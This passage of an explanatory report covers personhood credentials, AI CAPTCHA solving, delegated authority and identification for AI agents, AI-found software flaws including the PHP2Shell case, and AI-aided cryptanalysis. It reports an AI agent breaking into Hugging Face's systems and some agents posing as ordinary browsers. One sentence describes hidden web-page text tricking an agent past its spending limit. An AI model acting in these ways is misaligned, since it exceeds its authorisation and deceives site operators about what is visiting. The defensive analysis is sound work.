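Guo and colleagues got more encouraging results with AI-generated faces. After a short video and some practice questions, accuracy improved in most conditions and had not fallen significantly five months later. With some generators, however, the general course also made people reject more real photographs. The participants knew they were looking for fakes and had no other task, whereas a hospital employee answering email between patients may never stop to ask whether a message is fake.

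Training may be more useful for rehearsing a procedure. Staff can practise calling back to confirm every request to change a supplier's bank details, including those that look genuine, and managers can practise accepting these calls without annoyance. The San Diego trial did not test this kind of training.

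## Proving that someone is a person, and identifying AI agents

A passkey confirms that the same customer has returned to a website, and identity proofing attaches a name to that customer. The operator of an anonymous forum or a public consultation needs to know that 10,000 accounts belong to roughly 10,000 people, but doesn't need to know who they are.

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules. Bots generated nearly 18 million of them, according to *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024). Security researchers use the term "Sybil attack" for one actor posing as many people. The same method works on reviews and votes. If a shop has 200 genuine reviews averaging 3.2 stars, 300 fake five-star reviews raise the average to almost 4.3. In an auction, one buyer can send low offers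 from several accounts until the seller believes the item is worth little.

Watermarks and AI detectors don't solve this problem, because fake accounts don't have to publish anything AI-generated. A thousand of them can push a political message just by liking and reposting what real people wrote.

### Why CAPTCHAs stopped working

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as reading distorted letters, meant to be easy for people and too hard for software. When software couldn't solve one, bots could pass it to paid workers for a fraction of a cent. Even at a full cent each, solving one for every fake comment in 2017 would have cost $180,000, which a well-funded campaign could afford.

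AI models now solve many CAPTCHA puzzles. *COGNITION* (2025) found that models passed an average of 42.3% on the first try. Websites usually allow more than one try, and the study estimated that models would pass most puzzle types within three. Success rates stayed below 20% for six types, including counting dice and clicking on objects in order. But even at a 10% success rate, a model needs only about ten attempts per success, which software can easily make unless the site locks it out.

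Results still differ by model and puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced, did best in *HLL* (2026), a benchmark of ten puzzle types, but it made some errors. Most other models were far from reliable. A website could switch to the hardest puzzles for now, but these are also harder for people, especially those with poor eyesight, and the next model may solve them anyway.

### One credential for each person

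Adler and colleagues propose replacing the puzzle with a personhood credential, which shows that its holder is a real and distinct person without revealing which one. The proposal relies on AI being unable to turn up in person or break good cryptography. Each issuer must give a person at most one credential, and nobody must be able to use it to trace that person from one service to another, even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

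Suppose Maria wants a credential from her city. She takes her identity card to an office, where a clerk checks that nobody has already used that card to enrol. Her phone creates a key pair and keeps the secret key. The office adds the public key to a list of valid keys and separately records that her card has been used. It does not record which key is hers, and it must not store her enrolment time with the key, because that would connect the two records.

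Later, Maria wants to comment in an online consultation. Her phone uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. If her phone signed a message instead, the server would see which public key matched, and any other service could recognise the same key.

A common illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. Someone who sees the colours is always right, while someone who is guessing is right half the time and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. The friend ends up convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red. Maria's phone similarly uses mathematics to prove that it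 holds a secret key matching one of the keys on the city's list, without revealing to the server which one.

Maria could still give the same proof a thousand times and post a thousand comments. To prevent that, her phone calculates a number, called a nullifier, from the secret key and the name of the consultation, and proves that it did so correctly. The number is always the same for Maria in this consultation, so the server can refuse a second comment. Her number on a dating site would be different, and nobody can work out her key from either number. If she breaks the dating site's rules, the site can block her number without learning her name.

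The proof shows only that a credential holder took part. Maria could still let an AI model write her comment or run her account. Similarly, a reporter who asks an unknown source for such a proof would learn that a person is involved, but not whether the source is honest.

### When people rent out their credentials

The most practical weakness of these credentials is that people can sell or rent them out. Suppose a city has 100,000 credential holders, and 5,000 of them comment on a plan to build on a park, with 2,750 opposed and 2,250 in favour. If the city didn't require credentials, the developer could use a script to create any number of supporters. Because it does, to get a majority the developer would have to rent credentials from 501 people who did not comment. That is about 0.5% of the other 95,000 holders, and at £20 each it would cost about £10,000. If 2% of them rented out their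 credentials, the developer would gain 1,900 supporters and the plan would appear to have 60% support.

The danger depends heavily on turnout. If a share t of holders take part and a share a of those oppose the plan, the developer needs more than this share of the remaining holders:

t(2a − 1) / (1 − t)

With 55% opposed, the result is about 0.5% at a turnout of 5% and 10% at a turnout of 50%. The higher figure is more than 5,000 people, any of whom might tell a newspaper. The credential therefore protects a national vote better than a local consultation that few people notice.

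Making credentials expire or asking holders to prove themselves again limits the trade in stolen and sold credentials, but does less to stop renting. A holder can keep her phone and approve one comment for £20. She then can't submit her own comment to that consultation, but she may not have wanted to. Even so, an attacker who wanted 18 million fake comments would need 18 million people to cooperate, which is much harder than running a script.

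### Wallets, iris scans and acquaintances

Issuers have three main ways to check that nobody enrols twice: identity documents, body measurements and vouching by people who already belong.

Government documents are the most widely available way to prove that someone is a person in places where most people have them. The European Union's Digital Identity Wallet is an optional phone app for documents such as identity cards, driving licences and education records. Member states must offer it by 24 December 2026, but Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that 24 of the 27 would miss the deadline. In December a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline and that the European Commission was still working on certification requirements. Latvia now expects to launch its wallet in the first half of 2027 (Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely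 to launch in first half of 2027* (2026)).

The wallet mainly shows who someone is, so it becomes a personhood credential only if it can also hide the person's identity. Estonia's national card, for example, lets people sign contracts online but isn't designed to conceal who signed. British Columbia, Canada, already issues something closer to what Adler and colleagues propose.

World ID, formerly known as Worldcoin, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. Nearly everyone has an iris, including people without documents, but the system must compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. If it wrongly matched two strangers once in a million comparisons and 6 million people were enrolled, a newcomer would match about six of them by chance, and the system would turn that person away. At one error in a billion comparisons, it would turn away only about 0.6% of newcomers. A biometric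 scheme for a whole country must therefore be far more accurate than a phone that checks only its owner's face.

The project announced in July 2024 that it had reached 6 million sign-ups. By then several governments had investigated it or restricted its data collection, and some had lifted their restrictions. The company behind it has published the Orb's design, but a user still can't tell whether a particular Orb follows it. The project has a cryptocurrency, which gives people a financial reason to enrol and perhaps to sell their credentials. Sam Altman co-founded both that company and OpenAI. Several OpenAI employees co-wrote *Personhood credentials*, though the paper endorses no particular scheme.

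In a vouching scheme, existing members confirm that a newcomer is a real person, so the newcomer needs no documents or scans. Vouching is a good way to show that someone exists, but a poor way to show that they have enrolled only once, because a person with separate circles of friends at work and at home can get a credential through each. Vouching schemes have also stayed small. Proof of Humanity, one of the better known, had roughly 17,000 members in 2022.

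### Exclusion, surveillance and the power of issuers

About 850 million people have no official identity document, and others would struggle with the app. Adler and colleagues suggest offering several kinds of credential and keeping basic services open to people who have none. That helps, but a consultation that counts verified comments more heavily still gives less influence to people without a credential. A city could reduce the harm by also accepting comments in person, which are hard to fake in bulk.

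Surveillance is a more complicated objection. If the system works as designed, even a government that seizes every record can't follow Maria's credential from one site to another. But websites can still track her through her browser, and she has to trust that the app does what its makers promise. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) asks whether the EU can keep a wallet untraceable when each country builds its own. A personhood credential is more private than uploading a passport but less private than being asked for nothing, so its effect on privacy depends on whether websites use it to replace identity checks or add it where there were none.

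Issuers also gain power. An authoritarian government could refuse credentials to dissidents, or secretly create 100,000 imaginary citizens, whom the privacy protections would help to hide. Auditors could compare the number of keys on the list with the number of enrolment records, though a determined government could forge both. Adler and colleagues prefer to have several issuers so that nobody depends on a single issuer, but a person with three credentials may then get three accounts. If everyone else used just one credential, the developer in the park consultation would need only 167 people willing to rent out all three of theirs.

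### Giving an AI agent limited authority

Many people will want AI agents to use websites for them, so admitting only humans would shut out legitimate users. Website operators need to know whose agent they are dealing with and what that person has allowed it to do.

At present, someone who wants an agent to buy a train ticket may give it a password or card number and write "spend no more than £80" in the prompt. The limit then depends on the model, and hidden text on a malicious web page can trick the model into ignoring it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose putting the limit where the website can enforce it. Their design extends OpenID Connect, an existing standard for logging in to one service through another, and uses three signed tokens:

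- The user's ID token comes from a login provider and identifies the person.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can list its properties, such as being unable to process video.
- The delegation token carries the person's signature, hashes of the other two tokens, what the agent may do and when the permission ends.

The ticket website checks the signatures and hashes, then the limit and the date. It refuses a £200 ticket even if someone has tricked the agent into ordering one. It can't detect that the agent has ordered a £60 ticket for the wrong train, because that purchase is within the limit.

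South and colleagues recommend setting limits mainly on what the agent can reach, such as particular folders or accounts, because ordinary software can enforce those exactly. An AI model can translate a plain-language instruction into such rules for the person to approve. If people are asked for approval too often, they start to click "yes" without reading.

An agent may also hand part of the job to another agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes credentials that cryptographically prevent an agent from passing on more authority than it received. Withdrawing authority is harder, because the withdrawal has to reach every service along the chain.

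The person doesn't always have to give a name. If they use a personhood credential to delegate to the agent, the website's operator can tell that a real person is responsible for it and can limit each person to, say, five agents.

### Tracing an agent that causes harm

When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the traffic and ask it to intervene. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), the connection emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations met.

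In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare identifiers for AI agents to car number plates. Each running copy of an agent would have its own identifier, because two people can use the same product in very different ways. A website could block one copy without blocking the rest, and investigators could connect several agents that had split up a harmful task. A trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and reveal it only for good reason, such as legal action. This would protect most users' privacy, but the intermediary would be an attractive target for hackers. A criminal running an open-weight model could leave the identifier off, so websites would have to decide how to treat agents without one.

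Chan and colleagues also discuss certificates that describe an agent's safeguards. A similar scheme for websites has a discouraging record. TRUSTe certified privacy policies, often without checking them, and a 2009 study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

### Whether agents follow the web's existing rules

NIST is working on standards for agents through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Meanwhile, the web relies on older conventions. A website can list the pages that automated visitors should avoid in a file called robots.txt, and a visiting program normally gives its name in a line called the user agent. But a program can ignore the file or give a false name.

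*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. It found no documentation that 21 of them disclose by default that they are AI. Seven published stable names and network addresses that a website could check, while six used names and addresses that resembled those of human visitors. Only ChatGPT Agent digitally signed its requests. These counts are based on what companies documented, and the researchers did not test how the agents behaved.

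*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) did test behaviour, though for the simpler tools that fetch web pages to answer a user's question. Between September and November 2026, the researchers asked AI services about pages on their own websites and logged every visit. Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's never requested the file, and the researchers saw no sign that xAI's did. xAI's fetcher also presented itself as an ordinary browser and typically sent six requests for each question, while the other two sent one. Both test sites allowed every crawler, so the study couldn't show whether a fetcher that checked the rules would have obeyed a ban, though one that never reads the file can't follow it.

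OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply when a human starts the request. This argument has some merit, since the file was written for crawlers that copy whole websites, and a person's browser doesn't check it either. It is a weaker justification for hiding that the visitor is an AI agent, and the law hasn't settled whether developers may do that. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that in August 2026 an American appeals court cancelled a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent whose developer had chosen not to identify it.

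*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a file, agents.txt, with different rules for personal assistants, subscribers' agents and crawlers that collect training data. A website could enforce these rules against agents that have to show a delegation token. If agents only have to state their purpose, a crawler could claim to be a personal assistant.

Honest agents also have little to gain from identifying themselves. *Get In, Decide, Prove* reports that one large network now blocks the agents it recognises from pages with advertisements on new websites, unless the owner decides otherwise. An agent that passes for a browser may get in. Chan and colleagues suggest rewarding disclosure with a separate, faster channel for agents with higher limits. A website could also close that channel during an attack and keep its ordinary pages open to people. But if the ordinary pages work just as well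 for an agent, its developer has no reason to use the channel. To make those pages work less well for agents, the website would again have to tell agents from people.

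## Hardening software against AI-assisted attack

An attacker can bypass a strong login by exploiting a flaw in the software behind it, such as a mistake in how a web server handles memory. Developers release patches to fix these flaws, but the owner of each computer then has to install them.

When software has a flaw, defenders race to fix it before attackers can exploit it. Defenders have to find the flaw, then write, test, release and install a patch. Attackers have to find the same flaw and build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. AI speeds up the finding and the programming for both sides. It does much less to speed up installation when, for example, a technician has to wait until the night shift ends before restarting a server.

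### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which attackers have a working exploit and a particular computer has no patch. Suppose a hospital installs a patch 30 days after its release, and attackers need 45 days from the release to build an exploit. The hospital then has no exposure window, but if AI lets the attackers build the exploit in six hours, the window lasts almost the full 30 days.

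For an organisation with many computers, the total exposure is the sum of all their windows. Suppose it has N computers and patches half of the remaining ones every h days, and attackers are ready a days after the patch comes out. The total, in computer-days, is about

N × (h / ln 2) × 2^(−a/h)

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 computers and patches half of the remaining unpatched ones every two weeks. If attackers start exploiting the flaw 42 days after the patch is released, the organisation has about 2,500 computer-days of exposure, counting each day that one unpatched computer is open to attack. If they start after six hours, the total rises to about 20,000. To get back to roughly the old level, the organisation would have to patch half of its remaining computers every two days.

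Attackers were getting faster before the current AI models existed. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time from patch to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Verizon's 2024 review of data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to patch half of the flaws that the American government lists as under attack.

If attackers find a flaw before defenders do, they can exploit it before a patch exists. Until a patch is released, the system's owner can't fix the flaw by installing updates quickly, and can only disconnect the system or rely on some other defence.

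### AI that finds flaws and repairs them

The American defence research agency DARPA tested automatic repair in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven finalist teams built systems that searched 54 million lines of code without human help. Together the systems found 54 of the flaws DARPA had planted, more than three-quarters of the total, and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task.

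The low cost matters most because a volunteer project could afford it, even if it could never afford a professional audit. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and a patch that passes a competition's tests can still break something for users.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had earlier fixed 22 flaws that an older Claude model found. In a single release, it fixed 271 that Mythos Preview found. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, reports that new models abruptly raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

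Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about a dozen large technology, security and finance organisations and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. This gave defenders the head start described earlier, and let some of them repair flaws before others could find them. But a private company chose who counted as a defender, and a small utility could benefit only indirectly, by installing its suppliers' patches.

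The head start also exposed a shortage of people to write and check patches. When Anthropic announced the model, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. A flaw report is useful only after someone has confirmed it, and many AI-assisted reports are wrong. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors who read every report and try to reproduce the flaw before giving a verdict. Between July and October 2026, the group published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

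### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab carried out PHP's first outside audit in years. While fixing one of the problems Quarkslab reported, a PHP developer noticed signs of another in how PHP handled running out of memory. Nobody could show that an attacker could exploit it. Every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking older websites or requiring changes to many outside extensions. The security team decided by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, so work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure".

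AI-aided audits ended the argument by finding ways to run code on a PHP server without logging in. Earlier in 2026 the foundation had arranged a scan of PHP with Claude Mythos, and on 30 July the security firm Calif began an audit under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. A Calif researcher reported one way in on 11 August, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. The security firm Wiz reported another on 24 August. *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports Wiz's claim that AI had let one researcher do in a week what would have taken an expert team months.

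Wiz sells security products and so had a reason to dramatize, but the dates support the claim. The vulnerable code had been there for more than a decade before two teams reported the same fault on the same day. Attackers with similar tools could probably have found it too, so each week of secrecy was risky.

The patches took another ten weeks. The foundation shared them early with large web hosts and software distributors, under an embargo, so that most of the web could update on the day of the announcement. The foundation says this process, called coordinated disclosure, worked until two days before the planned date. On 20 October the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online. Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, and copies spread after it deleted the original. The foundation brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October, but could not release the patches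 sooner because developers were still packaging them (Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

Early on 21 October, the software distributor Chainguard released the patched version to its own customers, which protected them but also let any attacker study the patch while everyone else waited for it. Chainguard's chief executive said reports of attacks justified the decision. Barnes (2026) replied in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports did not hold up. Amazon then disclosed that it had seen an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the patches (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). That makes Chainguard's worry look more reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the early release was justified, because an exploit is less dangerous when a few skilled attackers have it than when thousands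 do.

Kelly (2026) reported in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* that security agencies told operators to patch at once or disconnect. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day, according to Greig. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes many operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had installed.

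No wave of break-ins came in the first week, though many people had expected one. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 internet addresses sending attacks by 25 October, and the number of new addresses each day was flat. No public exploit worked reliably on an ordinary PHP installation. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) recorded 209,276 attempts on its decoy servers by 28 October, of which two succeeded, both from the same address. These figures don't measure the success rate against real websites, because decoys differ from real websites and careful attackers avoid them.

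A smaller number of targeted attacks may have done more harm. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and entered a network connected to the American government. This is a single report, but it is consistent with the early attempts Amazon saw.

Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the alarm was an overreaction. The low number of confirmed break-ins isn't enough to tell, because rapid patching and disconnecting sites may have kept it low. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thinks the embargo largely worked and that luck also helped, since the flaws were hard to exploit. That seems the best reading so far. If it's right, the same response could work less well against the next flaw.

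Many servers are still exposed. VirusTotal (2026) identified 5.1 million addresses running PHP, and at least 758,000 (15%) disclosed a version that the project no longer supports. Many others don't disclose their version. Cran (2026), in *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619*, reports that about three in four servers that disclose a version run 8.1 or older, while the regular patches start at 8.2. An old version isn't always vulnerable, because the PHP team supplied minimal fixes for three older versions and some distributors maintain their own. Even so, Cisco's security team estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch. On 23 November, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported a related flaw, so even owners who had patched their servers had more work to do.

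### Languages that rule out memory errors

Both PHP flaws were memory errors. PHP's core is written in C, which requires programmers to keep track of which parts of memory are in use. If they make a mistake, the program may use leftover data, or data planted by an attacker, as if it were valid. Memory-safe languages prevent such errors automatically. Rust's compiler, for example, rejects most programs that could make them, and programmers must clearly mark any section where they switch the checks off.

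The best long-run evidence on Rust comes from Google's Android phone system. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 and 24% in 2024, and Google said the share fell below 20% in 2025. The yearly number of memory flaws also dropped, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so the share did not fall just because other flaws increased. Google made other security improvements in those years, so Rust may not account for the whole decline. More direct evidence is Google's estimate that Android's Rust code has about a thousand times fewer memory flaws per line than its C and C++ code.

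Android's engineers wrote most new code in safe languages instead of rewriting the old code. They relied on the finding that flaws become rarer as code ages, because people gradually discover and fix them. Five-year-old code had between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. But some flaws, as in the PHP case, survive for a decade because they are hard to find or exploit, and AI has made finding and exploiting them easier. Old C code that faces the internet may therefore need to be rewritten sooner than the Android figures suggest.

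Rust also doesn't prevent logic errors. If a hospital's programmer forgets to check whether a user may open a patient's file, unauthorized users can open it, whatever language the program is written in.

### What a mathematical proof covers

Formal verification proves that a program does what a written specification requires. The best-known example is the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the central part of an operating system, which controls access to memory and keeps programs apart. In 2009 seL4's developers completed a computer-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C matched their specification. Testing had found 16 defects in the code, and the proof work uncovered 144 more.

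The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of low-level code were correct. Later work checked the compiled program for some processors and proved that the kernel keeps programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission. The proofs did not cover the programs running on top of the kernel or timing leaks, in which one program learns a secret from how long another takes.

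DARPA tried the approach on vehicles in its HACMS programme between 2012 and 2017. In one trial, engineers put seL4 in an unmanned helicopter's mission computer and gave professional hackers control of the part that ran the camera. The hackers could crash that part but could not reach the flight controls. The engineers had proved only the separation between the helicopter's parts. They used safer languages for critical code and left the camera's ordinary software alone. The proof did not cover false satellite navigation signals, which can mislead software that works correctly.

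Formal verification has remained rare because it takes so much labor. The seL4 project took about 20 person-years, and at the same rate a million lines of code would take more than 2,000. AI models that write proofs should reduce this labor considerably, and a hallucinated proof does no harm because the proof checker rejects it. People would still have to decide what the specification should require, and if they omit something, a program with a valid proof can still have a flaw.

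### Containing an attack and rebuilding afterwards

Network segmentation divides an organisation's network into closed parts, applying the same principle of separation as the helicopter. If 500 computers share one open network, an intruder who controls one may reach all of them. Dividing them into ten closed segments of 50 would limit the first loss to 50. Segmentation should become more valuable as attackers automate, because a barrier already in place doesn't depend on somebody noticing the intruder in time. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on a well-defended company, but many real networks have no active defenders either.

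The shipping company Maersk recovered from a 2017 cyberattack with the help of a data copy that happened to be offline. In June of that year, the destructive program NotPetya spread through Maersk's worldwide network and wiped the servers that controlled who could log in to what. About 150 servers held copies of that data, but they were connected to update one another, and the attack destroyed all but one. The surviving copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the server offline. Maersk used it to rebuild about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days.

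A 2024 survey by the security company Sophos covered 2,974 organisations hit by ransomware. Attackers tried to reach the backups in 94% of cases and succeeded in 57% of those attempts. When the backups survived, 46% of organisations recovered within a week, compared with 26% when they did not. The median recovery cost was $375,000 with intact backups and $3 million without. These gaps may overstate the benefit of backups, because organisations with good backups are probably better run in other ways and Sophos sells protection against ransomware. But intact backups almost certainly help, since an organisation can't restore files from a copy it has lost.

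Backups have to be complete, and technicians need to practise restoring them, because an untested copy may be unusable. Backups also don't stop a criminal from threatening to publish stolen data.

### What the insurance claims show

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that began in 2014, certifies organisations that have five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on user accounts and protection against malicious software. The government says organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims for cyber incidents.

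That correlation may not be causal, because organisations choose whether to apply. A firm that seeks a certificate may already have a capable technician and cautious managers. The insurance may also differ. Small British firms that certify the whole organisation can get a free policy with the certificate, and a firm that didn't shop for cover may be less likely to remember it and claim.

A 92% reduction means that uncertified organisations claim 12.5 times as often. If the controls did nothing, the organisations that applied would have to have been at least 12.5 times safer to begin with. That would require very strong selection, so the controls probably help, though nobody knows how much. The government could learn more by offering free certification to a random half of the small firms that ask for it and comparing the two groups' later incidents, including those that never become claims.

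An American study by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan found a smaller difference for patching alone. Companies that patched serious flaws within seven days were about half as likely to have a cyber incident, but only 24% of companies patched that quickly. This comparison has the same weakness. Cyber Essentials allows 14 days for important updates, which was reasonable when attackers needed weeks. If an exploit is ready in six hours, an organisation could comply fully and still be exposed for almost two weeks.

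### Systems that nobody can patch quickly

A hospital can't always install a patch when it comes out. The manufacturer of a scanner may need to test the change first, and the hospital may need the scanner every day. ARPA-H, an American health research agency, says health care takes an average of 491 days to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in most industries. A factory or power station may stop its control equipment for maintenance only once a year. Some of that equipment is decades old, and its manufacturer may no longer exist.

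Owners can put a filter in front of such a system to block requests that look like a known attack. CrowdSec had a filter for the PHP flaws working nearly four hours before the official patch. A filter is quick to install and easy to remove, but it provides only temporary protection because it doesn't repair the flaw and may miss a new version of the attack. For an old industrial controller, strict network segmentation is usually better. The controller rarely needs the internet, though a supplier's remote maintenance link may connect it anyway.

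Several programmes try to help organisations that lack staff or money. In 2024, ARPA-H announced more than $50 million for UPGRADE, which aims to build digital copies of hospital equipment so that software can find flaws and test repairs without touching a machine in use. Microsoft offers small rural hospitals in the United States discounts of up to 75% on its security products and free assessments. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, offers water utilities free scans of their internet-facing systems for known flaws. OpenAI offers Daybreak credits to water utilities and grid operators.

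UPGRADE addresses the hardest part of the problem, the fear that a repair will stop a machine that patients need. Scans and AI credits are less useful to a utility whose only technician already has a list of flaws and no time to fix them. Such a utility may benefit more from a contractor who replaces one obsolete controller than from a model that finds ten new flaws in that controller.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

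People who expect AI to favor attackers point out that an attacker may need only one unpatched flaw, while defenders have to fix every important one. Defenders also have to test whether a patch will disrupt the systems that depend on the software, and attackers don't need to do this for an exploit. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) notes that AI companies' security analyses already show criminals and groups associated with governments using AI tools in cyber operations.

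The optimists reply that a program contains a limited number of flaws. Its developers have the source code and can run the best models on it before release, so they might eventually remove nearly all the flaws that anyone could find. Mozilla's engineers took this view after the Firefox results. Attackers often have to work without the source code, and they lose an exploit once developers patch the flaw it uses.

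Fixing most of a program's flaws can still leave it open to attack. Suppose a program has 100 findable flaws, the developers fix 90, and an attacker finds ten of the original 100 at random. The attacker has about a 67% chance of finding at least one that still works. If the developers fix 99, the chance falls to 10%. It is lower still if both sides use similar models, because the models will tend to find the same flaws, which the developers will already have fixed.

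AI favours defenders of software such as Firefox, which has a well-funded developer and updates itself on most computers, but it favours attackers where patches are installed slowly or not at all, as on PHP servers that may never get one. It could therefore make the best-maintained systems safer and neglected ones more dangerous, even on the same network.

The balance also depends on the people who patch open-source software. Whittaker notes that reports of flaws in PHP are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same, and that large companies don't pay their share for software they rely on. The foundation says its funding allowed several people to work on the October patches full time, and eventually around the clock and through weekends.

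## Replacing cryptography before it breaks

A computer can safely install a patch from the internet because it first checks the developer's digital signature. Passkeys, C2PA records, website certificates and many payment systems also rely on signatures, and nearly all of these signatures depend on one of two mathematical problems. RSA is safe only while nobody can factor very large numbers. Elliptic-curve schemes add a public point on a curve to itself a secret number of times and publish the result, and they are safe only while nobody can work out the secret number from that result.

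If someone found a fast way to calculate secret keys from public keys, criminals could forge updates, logins and signed photographs at the same time, on products from companies that have nothing else in common. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. For example, a thief who stole a website's passkey database could use the public keys stored there to calculate each customer's secret key and forge their logins.

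### Reading old messages and forging new ones

Cryptography also lets two computers agree on a secret key while strangers listen. Suppose a clinic's laptop and a hospital's server both know the numbers 23 and 5. The laptop picks the secret number 6, divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The server picks 15, divides 5¹⁵ by 23 and sends the remainder, 19. The laptop then divides 19⁶ by 23, the server divides 8¹⁵ by 23, and both get the remainder 2, which becomes their shared key. An eavesdropper who has seen 8 and 19 still needs the 6 or the 15 to calculate the key. Finding either is easy with numbers this small but infeasible with numbers of several hundred digits. Elliptic-curve key exchange does the same thing with points on a curve.

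An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and read it after somebody breaks the key exchange. Upgrading the encryption later does not protect traffic already recorded. America's National Security Agency (NSA) wrote in a December 2026 advisory that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

Signatures mostly don't have this problem. Someone who breaks a signature scheme in 2035 can't use it to log in to a bank in 2026, so a bank that stops accepting the scheme before it breaks is safe. The exception is a signature that people still need to trust years later. A signature made on a photograph in 2026 would prove little in a 2040 dispute if anyone could have forged it by then. A newspaper can prevent this by having the photograph's hash signed and dated with a newer scheme before the old one breaks.

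### What AI broke in 2026

Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. Nobody has built one, but NIST published three post-quantum standards in August 2024 to prepare for that possibility: ML-KEM for key exchange, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. In 2026, AI became a second reason for organisations to switch quickly.

The first result came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that was a candidate in NIST's standards process. The model needed about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The attack effectively halved the scheme's key strength. For a scheme with 128-bit strength, that would cut the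 work of an attack from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, which a wealthy attacker can manage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so no user was harmed.

The model also sped up an attack on a version of the AES-128 cipher with seven rounds of scrambling. The attack doesn't work on the full cipher, which has ten. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that outsiders can check the HAWK attack by running the code on a weaker version and seeing whether it recovers the key. A modest speed-up like the AES one is harder to check, and even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

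Green argued that there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking cryptography, because the world is still choosing its next set of methods (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is true of HAWK, but a flaw in a method that billions of devices already use is much harder to deal with.

In September, engineers with AI coding agents twice broke the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number, which had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reported that Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896. The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics chips and used no new mathematics. By the standard formula for this method, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much computation as factoring an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of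 times as much. Weis said many organisations with large fleets of these chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. Websites use keys of at least 2,048 bits, but some old equipment still uses shorter ones.

### The lattice papers

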